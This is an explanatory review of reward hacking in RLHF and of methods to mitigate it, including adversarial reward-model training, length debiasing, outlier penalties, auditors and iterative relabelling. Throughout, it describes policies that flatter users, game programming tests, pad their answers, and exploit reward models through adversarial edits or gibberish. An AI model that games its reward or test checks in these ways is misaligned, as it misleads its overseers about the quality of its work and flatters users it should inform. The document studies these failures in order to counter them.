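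Two rounds were enough to defeat this attacker, but it can find only errors on which the two reward models disagree. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Adv-RM with their own method. Adv-RM preserved the policy's usefulness better than the other existing defences, but the policy still often flattered users and gamed programming tests. They think this happened because both reward models had learned the same biases from their training data. Gaming fell further when they retrained a reward model on the output of their own attacker, which doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. They still regard retraining as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around.

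### Combining several kinds of attack

Adv-RM trains on whatever its attacker finds. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) instead chose four kinds of attack in advance and tested how well training on one protects against the others. They studied both reward models and models that rank search results, which also score texts.

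The first kind makes crude edits, such as swapping letters or repeating words. The second swaps tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It uses the reward model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score, to choose the swaps. The third inserts an unrelated sentence. For these three, the reward model's training loss includes a penalty whenever the altered answer $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original $y$:

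$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. The fourth kind changes the numbers that represent each token inside the model instead of the text. It shifts them slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and the model learns to rank the answers correctly despite the shift. None of this needs a second reward model or a trained attacker.

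To test the result, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, that all their reward models ranked correctly. A search program edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one. The search had up to 512 steps and tried 256 versions at each step. For inserted sentences, an attack succeeded if adding an irrelevant sentence to the good answer raised its score. These are the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, where failed searches count as 512 steps in the averages:

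| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Average steps | Success, combined training | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Word substitutions | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | n/a | 0.03% | n/a |

The word-substitution attack was not among the four kinds used in training. It uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context, so its output reads more naturally than the other editing attacks' output. Combined training made it about 70% slower, but it still succeeded 97% of the time. This is worrying for RLHF because a policy also tends to write fluent text.

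Training against edits gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success of inserted sentences only from 2.33% to 2.04%, while training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.03%. Training on inserted sentences reduced the success of crude edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Training the search-ranking models against one of these threats sometimes made them more vulnerable to the other.

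Success rates also depend heavily on how long the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search made one of their defended models look much safer than it was. The number of steps an attack needs is therefore more informative than whether it eventually succeeds, and it is more closely related to how long a reward model can withstand training.

Larger reward models were not always more resistant to attacks. Among three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter version generally resisted attacks better than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions. In the OpenAI experiments, however, larger reward models reliably delayed the turning point, so resistance to attacks may not predict how long a reward model lasts in training.

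*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors with less computation. It builds an answer one token at a time from a model's likely next words, choosing those that push the reward model's score in the wrong direction. This produces both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores, whereas Adv-RM looks only for the latter. REFORM creates variants for only 5% of the training pairs. The retrained reward model was on average more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, and policies trained on it kept their quality. The tests covered only known disturbances and finished policies, so they don't show whether policies could train longer before gaming the reward model.

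### Less drift from the starting model

Tamber and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters with RLHF. The runs lasted about 640 steps and used roughly 330,000 answers. Policies trained on the more robust reward models had a lower KL distance per token, and stronger adversarial training lowered it further.

Gemini 3 Flash then judged the finished 8-billion-parameter policies against each other on 1,774 prompts. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the policy trained on the medium-strength robust reward model won 46.3% of the time and the ordinary policy won 42.6%; the rest were ties. With a penalty of 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, though modest.

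Lower KL distance could mean that the policy found fewer ways to game the reward model, or just that it learned less. If it did learn less, uniformly flatter scores from the robust reward model would not explain why, because the training method rescaled the scores in every batch, which would have kept the training signal just as strong.

The results with different KL penalties also suggest that adversarial training did more than hold the policy back. With the ordinary reward model, strengthening the penalty reduced how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model from 55.5% to 52.5%. With adversarial training, the policy also moved less, but its results were slightly better, which suggests that more of its movement was real improvement.

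The same comparison suggests that the ordinary policy was still benefiting from moving further, so it may not have reached its turning point. The experiment therefore shows that a more robust reward model can produce a better policy from a run of the same length, but it doesn't show how much longer the run could have continued. The baseline can also vary widely between experiments. An ordinary reward model still gave a useful result after 640 steps here, while the ordinary runs in the Adv-RM experiments peaked at 50 to 80 steps.

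### The record in image recognition and Go

Other fields have used adversarial training for much longer, with discouraging results. In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make an image classifier give almost any label. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier labelled as guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem over about ten years. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off for four years.

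Many defences failed as soon as someone tested them properly. Carlini describes one from a leading security conference that appeared to make the classifier more accurate under attack. Changing one character in the attack code reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5%. Stronger defences help only partly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites one of the best available in 2023, which classified 74% of ordinary images correctly but only 43% of images with small adversarial changes.

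Go programs that play far better than any human can still lose to an attacker that makes only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. The attack exploits KataGo's poor evaluation of groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

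KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the retrained program, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, the attacker won 92% of games. Rebuilding the program with a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

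The remaining defence was the closest to Adv-RM. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each round's version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games. The final version was also largely safe from all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final version, won 81% of games against it. Attacking the final version took considerably more computing when it searched more deeply, so the training did give some protection.

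Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trap, and people could counter them easily. After nine rounds, the program had learned to recognise particular versions of the trap but not the general pattern. A reward model might similarly learn to reject the kind of unpunctuated text its attacker produced and still overrate another kind of careless writing.

This makes Adv-RM's stopping rule look weak. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their own attack no longer worked, but each new version of the Go program had also learned to beat the attacker it trained against. A harder test would use a new attacker with a different second reward model, or an attacker that doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models.

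More rounds of adversarial training might fix more of the reward model's errors, but keeping the attacker and the reward model balanced is difficult. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats training as a game between a text generator and a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. In the paper's analysis, the game stabilizes under certain training rules, but the paper concludes that stability in large-scale training needs further study.

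### The search that RLHF performs

A reward model in RLHF has to resist only the search that the policy's training carries out, which may be much less demanding than resisting every possible attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges, despite its generally pessimistic case, that the adversary may be just a fairly simple optimisation process. Beigi and colleagues also describe ordinary RLHF as putting milder pressure on a reward model than a dedicated attacker does.

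The results for Adv-RM support this. Human raters confirmed 79% to 100% of the dedicated attacks but only 18% to 24% of those from ordinary policies trained for three times too long. Bukharin and colleagues found that these over-trained policies often still wrote good answers, with small flaws such as too much formatting. In tests with a gold model, at most 3% of these policies' answers met the strict standard for a successful attack.

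The difference arises partly because Adv-RM's attacker earns most of its reward by writing answers that a second reward model scores badly. An ordinary policy has no such incentive, and it can often raise its score by writing a better answer. The KL penalty also discourages it from moving far from normal language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers from GPT-5, but an ordinary policy may never write anything like it.

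For this reason, the record in Go may be too pessimistic a guide. The Go attackers had no aim except to beat one opponent.

However, the amount of search grows with the length of the run, so a reward model that withstands 80 steps of training may fail at 800. The counter-argument therefore gives good reason to expect somewhat longer runs, but much less to expect indefinite ones. The balance of computing is also less favourable to the defender than in Go. The new Go attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, whereas the ordinary policy run in the Adv-RM study used six times as much as training its reward model. That ratio understates the computing behind the reward model, because both it and the policy started from a pretrained model that had already taken a lot of computing to train.

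Ordinary training can also find errors that a dedicated attack misses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores process reward models gave to incorrect mathematics solutions. The attack failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose average score for the incorrect solutions fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 added tokens. But when they trained policies on the scores of process reward models, the policies earned more than 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The policy trained on the Qwen model learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little and leaving out the substance of the solution.

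The attack probably failed because it could only add text to a wrong solution. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, so added text was unlikely to raise the score. The policy, however, could replace the whole solution. Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, it won't fail by chance. His argument applies to RLHF only if the attacker can produce everything the policy can, which this attacker couldn't.

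Resisting an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will last through a long run, and failing one doesn't mean it will be useless. Carlini thinks text may be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible inputs, but that it is much harder to tell whether a defence works. He says he can usually find out in two days for an image classifier. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to run RLHF and see how long gaming takes to appear.

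## Correcting known shortcuts and flagging suspect answers

Developers already know, without an adversarial search, that reward models tend to overrate long, polished and flattering answers, so they can try to remove those preferences directly. For faults they don't know about in advance, they can look for signs that a high-scoring answer exploits one and lower that answer's reward.

A reward model picks up a shortcut when it learns to reward a feature that predicts raters' choices but isn't the reason for them. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a set of human comparisons in which raters preferred the longer answer 66% of the time, so a reward model that measured only length would be right 66% of the time. The paper's ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 70.1% of the time. It got 86.8% of the pairs right when raters preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% when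 they preferred the shorter one. Agreement with the user can also become a shortcut if raters more often choose answers that share their own opinions.

### Taking length out of the score

ODIN gives the reward model two scoring layers and trains their sum to predict the raters' choices. Extra loss terms push one score to correlate with response length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the other.

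ODIN cut the rank correlation between reward score and response length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by less than a point. When GPT-4 compared policies with responses of similar length, those trained with ODIN generally did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even though some of the ordinary runs had a reward cap or a length penalty and Chen and colleagues used more compute to tune them. Human raters also preferred ODIN's policies, although they had been instructed to value brevity. The runs ended at step 702, and the researchers pooled results from different runs and stages, so the study doesn't show whether ODIN changed the point at which further training starts to make the policy worse.

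ODIN also weakened the shortcut without removing it. On pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than chance. One possible reason is that ODIN removes the correlation between score and length across answers to many prompts, while RLHF depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. For example, the answers to one prompt might have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. Score and length are uncorrelated over the four answers, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher.

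*RRM* (2024) aims to stop reward models from relying on any feature unrelated to the prompt. It adds training pairs in which an answer written for the prompt is preferred to one taken from a different prompt. The answer from the other prompt may be just as long and well formatted, so only relevance reliably predicts which answer is preferred. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better policies, and Bukharin and colleagues also found the approach effective.

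However, the added pairs only dilute the shortcut. If longer answers win 66% of the original pairs and 50% of an equal number of added pairs, they win 58% overall. But they still win 66% of the comparisons between two relevant answers, and a policy that stays on topic produces only relevant answers.

### Changing the reward model's internal features

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information about an answer can reach the score. The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers with random noise added, and its loss includes a charge for the information that the list carries:

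$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the noisy list, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution, and $\eta$ scales the penalty. If every answer produced the standard normal distribution, the penalty would be zero, but the reward model couldn't tell answers apart. Training therefore keeps details that help predict the raters' choices and drops the rest.

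In experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward fell late in training with an ordinary reward model. With InfoRM, it was still rising when the runs ended, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. This is good evidence that InfoRM delays the decline, but the runs were too short to show by how much.

The bottleneck handles randomly flipped labels well because random errors have no pattern to keep. A real bias is harder to remove because if length predicts the raters' choices, the bottleneck keeps it along with the features that matter.

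Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry loss makes some of the reward model's internal vectors too large, which leads to overconfident scores on unfamiliar answers. They add the square of each batch's average score to the loss, which keeps the scores centred on zero. In a five-epoch run, gold reward stalled in the second half with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with the centred one. In another experiment with larger reward models, centring shortened the policy's answers by 39% but raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, only from 8.41% to 9.02%.

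It isn't clear why centring works. The researchers say that it restrains extreme scores, but two answers scoring 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar term in a reward model for images and text, and left it out of the default design. That decision was based on the reward model's own performance, so it is weak evidence about long RLHF runs.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit a finished reward model without retraining it. They take pairs in which the model preferred a flawed answer to a good one, and average the differences between the two answers' internal features to get a direction for each type of flaw. They then remove those directions from the weights $w$ of the final scoring layer:

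$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

$P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the flawed directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Across eight reward models, the edit raised average accuracy on the targeted flaws from 62% to 86%. Three of the models became slightly less accurate on other flaws. These tests all used static benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited reward model.

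Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the reward model's preference for a flaw, but the researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, which reverse it. One flaw they tested was leaving necessary caveats out of legal answers, so a policy trained with RLHF for long enough against the edited reward model might learn to fill its answers with caveats.

### When one shortcut closes

A policy that can't raise its score by writing more may be able to raise it by flattering the user. As a hypothetical example, suppose an answer's score is its quality plus its length plus half its flattery. Among the starting policy's answers, the three features are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gold reward is the policy's average quality minus a penalty, which is 0.2 times the sum of the squares of its average length and average flattery. The optimal policy then reaches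 its gold peak at these values:

| At the gold peak | Both shortcuts open | Length shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 2 | 10 |
| Average length | 2 | 0 |
| Average flattery | 1 | 5 |
| Gold reward | 1 | 5 |
| KL distance | 4.5 | 62.5 |

Removing the length shortcut greatly delays the point at which quality starts to fall, and raises its peak. The run then ends because of flattery, which has reached five times its earlier level. Real gains would be smaller because quality can't keep rising linearly, but the example shows that a correction can be worth making even if it doesn't allow training to continue indefinitely.

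Rafailov and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they added a length correction to DPO and tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts. The win rate still rose and then fell as KL distance grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. At small KL distances, the corrected policy did worse than the ordinary one.

DPO has no separate reward model and doesn't sample new answers during training, so a correction such as ODIN's might do better in RLHF. But the result shows that length was not the only cause of the decline. The researchers also found that smaller policies relied more on length than larger ones, so correcting for length may help the strongest policies least.

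### Detecting outliers

Developers can't list every shortcut in advance, so some methods look for suspicious answers instead. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that gamed answers tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's internal features. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

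Here $s$ is the list of features for the new answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the starting model's answers. The distance is large when an answer differs from the mean in a way that the starting model's answers rarely do. AdvPO's uncertainty measure is similar, but compares the answer with the reward model's training data.

The researchers subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. They also track the share of answers that are extreme outliers, which gives developers a warning sign without a gold model. An earlier version of this indicator jumped between steps 600 and 700 of a run with an ordinary reward model.

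The penalty helped most where InfoRM alone was weak. On prompts that test harmlessness, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Adding the outlier penalty to InfoRM raised wins to 33.9% and reduced losses to 27.1%.

GPT-4 identified the gamed answers by looking for known patterns, such as repetition and excessive caution, so less familiar kinds of gaming may not stand out as clearly. The penalty may also limit improvement during a long run, because better answers should also differ from the starting model's, and distance alone can't distinguish them from gamed answers.

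### An auditor trained against a hacker

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, trains a detector to make that distinction. It starts with an ordinary reward model, which stays fixed throughout, and trains two other models against each other. The hacker is a copy of the starting policy that learns to exploit the reward model. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. For each answer, the hacker earns:

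$$R(x,y) + 0.5\,\log A(x,y)$$

A KL penalty also keeps the hacker's answers close to normal language. The logarithm is near zero when the auditor rates an answer as trustworthy and strongly negative when it doesn't, so the hacker gains most from answers that both models wrongly score well.

The auditor learns from the preferred answers in the human data, as examples of genuine quality, and from the hacker's answers, as examples of exploits. Some of the hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the researchers keep only those with a high value of:

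$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer's features to the hacker's matches the direction from the rejected answer's features to the preferred answer's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the hacker's 3, so $G$ is 2. If the directions nearly match and $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.2. If they are unrelated and $C$ is 0, $S$ is 2, and the hacker's answer looks much more like an exploit.

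To keep the contest balanced, the auditor updates only when the hacker is getting past it. It also keeps training on exploits it previously missed so it doesn't forget them.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a new policy with PPO on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$. They set $\gamma$ to 2 for flattery and length, and to 3 for programming. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores barely separated them. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, an answer with the average genuine figures would earn about 0.72, and one with the average exploit figures about 0.04. (The formula requires positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

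The genuine answers in this test came from the preference data and the exploits from a model, so the auditor may partly have learned to recognise the hacker's style. The policies it helped train are better evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Gamed code | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
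| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

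The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary PPO roughly doubled the sycophancy rate, and the auditor prevented almost all of that increase. The other defences also reduced sycophancy, but they lowered helpfulness by 6 to 14 points compared with PPO, while the auditor lowered it by only 0.6 points. Some of the other defences' benefit may therefore have come from the policy learning less overall.

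Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers worked less well than using the auditor, so better examples of exploits don't fully explain the gain. The auditor was less successful on programming, where the policy still gamed 18.4% of its solutions, nearly five times the starting rate.

Under ordinary PPO, true performance eventually fell on all three tasks while the proxy reward kept rising. With the auditor, true performance kept improving or stayed closely tied to the reward until the runs ended. This suggests that the auditor delays the decline, but Beigi and colleagues don't report how many steps the runs took or any results from longer runs.

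### Whether a frozen auditor would last

Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen auditor can withstand RLHF because it has already trained against a hacker rewarded for evading it. The Adv-RM results give this argument some support. But the product of the reward model's score and the auditor's estimate is still a fixed, learned score. A policy can raise this score by fooling the auditor instead of writing better answers, and a longer run gives it more chances to do so.

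How soon this might happen depends partly on how many exploits the auditor misses. In the researchers' tests, it missed 8.6% of sycophantic ones. If it misses the same share of the exploits that the starting policy could produce, then producing only the missed exploits requires a KL distance from that policy just 2.5 greater than producing all of them. The final policy also trains under a weaker KL penalty than the hacker did (0.05 against 0.1). A long run could therefore take it to answers unlike any that the auditor saw in training.

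An auditor may work less well against kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. One trained only on sycophancy roughly halved the length of the policy's answers, but reduced gamed code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on programming reduced it to 19.6%. Exploits can also spread between tasks. Training a model only to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. A policy audited on one task may therefore learn habits on other tasks that make it worse at the audited one.

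Auditors of this kind may be unable to detect some faults. If the raters favour flattery, the auditor's examples of genuine quality will include flattering answers. The auditor also can't distinguish an exploit from a good answer if the reward model's internal features don't.

Researchers could test the frozen auditor by training a new hacker against it, as others did with KataGo's defences, using a weaker KL penalty and more training steps than the first hacker had. Beigi and colleagues don't report such a test.

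## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A frozen reward model or auditor has to resist gaming by the policy for the whole run. Developers can relax this requirement by periodically asking people to compare the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on the results. If the policy has learned to game the old reward model, the raters should see examples and mark them down. The exploit then earns high reward only until the next update, so each reward model has to last for only one stage of the run.

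### Fresh labels for current answers

Updating the reward model during training is an older idea than RLHF for language models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used comparisons to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The researchers normally gathered comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them all at the beginning, the agents did poorly. The agents' behaviour changed as they learned, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

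Bai and colleagues applied the same principle to a language assistant, updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. They reported that this efficiently improved both the data and the models. Part of the benefit probably comes from labeling better answers. The original data contain few answers as good as those a later policy writes, and a long training run depends on the reward model ranking the best answers correctly.

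### Four rounds of relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much repeated relabelling reduces gaming. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and simulated raters for studying RLHF cheaply. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

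The experiment had four rounds. In each, the policy from the previous round wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated almost every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, which was ordinary RLHF, gold reward dropped below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL distances, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, though, and a little gaming remained after four. Average scores also hid part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues found that the mismatch between the full distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again at large KL distances in every round.

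The researchers tried training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons collected so far, and on a constant-size sample from all rounds. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200.

The version that used only the latest comparisons shows the effect of fresh labels most clearly. Its reward model had no more data than the first round's, yet it prevented the collapse, so the improvement came from labelling different answers rather than more answers.

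The extra gain from using every round's data is harder to interpret, because by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much data. In the OpenAI experiments, reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 may help unusually much. The study didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, all collected at once, which would have been a useful control. Old comparisons may also be useful in themselves, because in this part of the study the policy went back to the starting model at the beginning of each round, and only the first round's data contain that model's answers.

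Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did no better overall than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a great deal, and by the fourth round they came close to training on all the data. Combining scores requires running several reward models on every answer, while pooling the data means each new reward model takes more compute to train than the last.

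This process may never reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same after a policy is trained against it, the results are labelled and the reward model is retrained. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence to a stable model, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. RLHF generally doesn't meet that condition, because a small change in scores can greatly change which answers the best policy gives. The policy could in principle keep moving from one exploit to another, although the narrowing gap over four rounds suggests that it didn't do so here.

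### Starting over or carrying on

The policy's starting point in each round mattered a great deal. Bai and colleagues started every new policy from the same initial model, which discards the previous policy's training but keeps the labels. Wolf and colleagues compared this with continuing from the last policy, and with a compromise that averages the weights of the last policy and the model it started from.

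Starting over was the most reliable. Policies that carried on gamed the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes gives, so correcting the reward model does little for a policy that always responds in the same bad way. The reward models were not the main problem, because policies that started over kept improving when the data was sampled the same way. The compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

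The best results in this study came from a final policy that had trained for only 6,000 steps, although the four rounds took 24,000 in total. Its reward model let it move further from its starting point before quality suffered, which is a gain. But a developer who wants to keep improving one policy for longer would need to continue training that same policy in each round, and this approach failed in the study.

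Continuing to train the same policy might work better if each round ended sooner. Every round in the study lasted 6,000 steps, even when gold reward had collapsed, and Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters when the policy doesn't start over. So relabelling extends training only if the developer can still tell when to pause. The policy was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might recover more easily.

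### Updates from a rule checker

People can't label answers after every training step, but a program sometimes can. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a reward model at each step of the policy's training on mathematics problems. The new correctness labels came from Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with a reference answer.

Such a program could supply the reward directly, but it often rejects correct answers. In a test on mathematics answers, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of the correct answers. It usually missed the others because it couldn't read their format. About 28% of the answers it rejected were correct. A learned reward model can handle unusual formats, but the policy can game it. Cooper uses the reward model to score the policy and the program to keep the reward model accurate.

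At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates. The method then picks one solution that the program accepts. An assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the result doesn't match the reference. The reward model trains on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, learning to score the original above the altered copy. If the method can't construct a valid pair, it skips the update for that problem.

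The researchers compared this with training on the program's verdicts alone and with training on the same reward model kept frozen. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. These averages are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because two of the paper's printed averages for Qwen don't match those scores.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
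|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule checker only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at each step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The frozen reward model was good by the usual standard, judging 89.4% of answers correctly on a reward-model benchmark and outperforming models up to six times its size. Even so, the policy's accuracy on one of the test sets fell sharply around step 120, while the reward rose to almost its maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

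The updates changed the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark by less than half a point throughout training, so an ordinary accuracy test did not detect whatever prevented the gaming. The mechanism is also unclear. The wrong answers in the training pairs are altered copies of good solutions, so the reward model never directly learns that the policy's own exploits are bad. Perhaps the policy's correct solutions keep the reward model trained on the policy's current style, or perhaps the scores change too often for any one exploit to keep working.

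Cooper is good evidence that updating the reward model can keep a run going after a frozen one would have ruined it. It is weaker evidence that a learned reward was worth having on these problems, because the rule checker alone did almost as well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on field-specific tools for checking answers, which most uses of RLHF lack. Some developers instead revise a written list of criteria as training proceeds, and this approach requires a judge to apply the criteria.

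### Human music as the standard

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, updated part of the reward without new labels. Their policy accompanies a live melody with chords and must choose each chord before hearing the note it accompanies. A set of learned reward models scores how well the chords fit the melody. The policy games this score by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody, and a KL penalty alone did not prevent this.

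The researchers added a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in collections of pop and folk songs. If it estimates a probability $D$ that a sequence $y$ came from the songs, the policy earns an extra reward:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

A sequence with a $D$ of 0.9 earns a reward of 2.3, while one with a $D$ of 0.1 earns only 0.1. The discriminator keeps training to tell the policy's latest output from a fixed set of human-written songs, so it can learn to detect a new pattern in that output soon after the pattern emerges.

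Training two networks against each other is often unstable. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it gives all the policy's sequences a $D$ close to zero. They then all get almost no extra reward, so the reward barely distinguishes the more natural sequences from the rest. The reward also changes while the policy trains on it. To address this, Wu and colleagues limited how often the discriminator updated. For the first 200 steps, it updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the policy's average extra reward over its last three updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63, so it paused whenever the policy fell behind. Beigi and colleagues used a similar rule for their auditor, but they froze the auditor before training the final policy.

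On melodies the policy hadn't seen, the discriminator made the chords more varied without making them fit the melody less well. The same system without the discriminator matched the melody well but lost variety. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the new one, an earlier one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained only to imitate songs. On average, they rated the new system highest for how well and how fast it adapted and for how much control they felt. Its lead over the earlier reinforcement learning system was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Those two systems also differed in other ways, including their training data, so the simulated comparison on unseen melodies is better evidence of the discriminator's effect.

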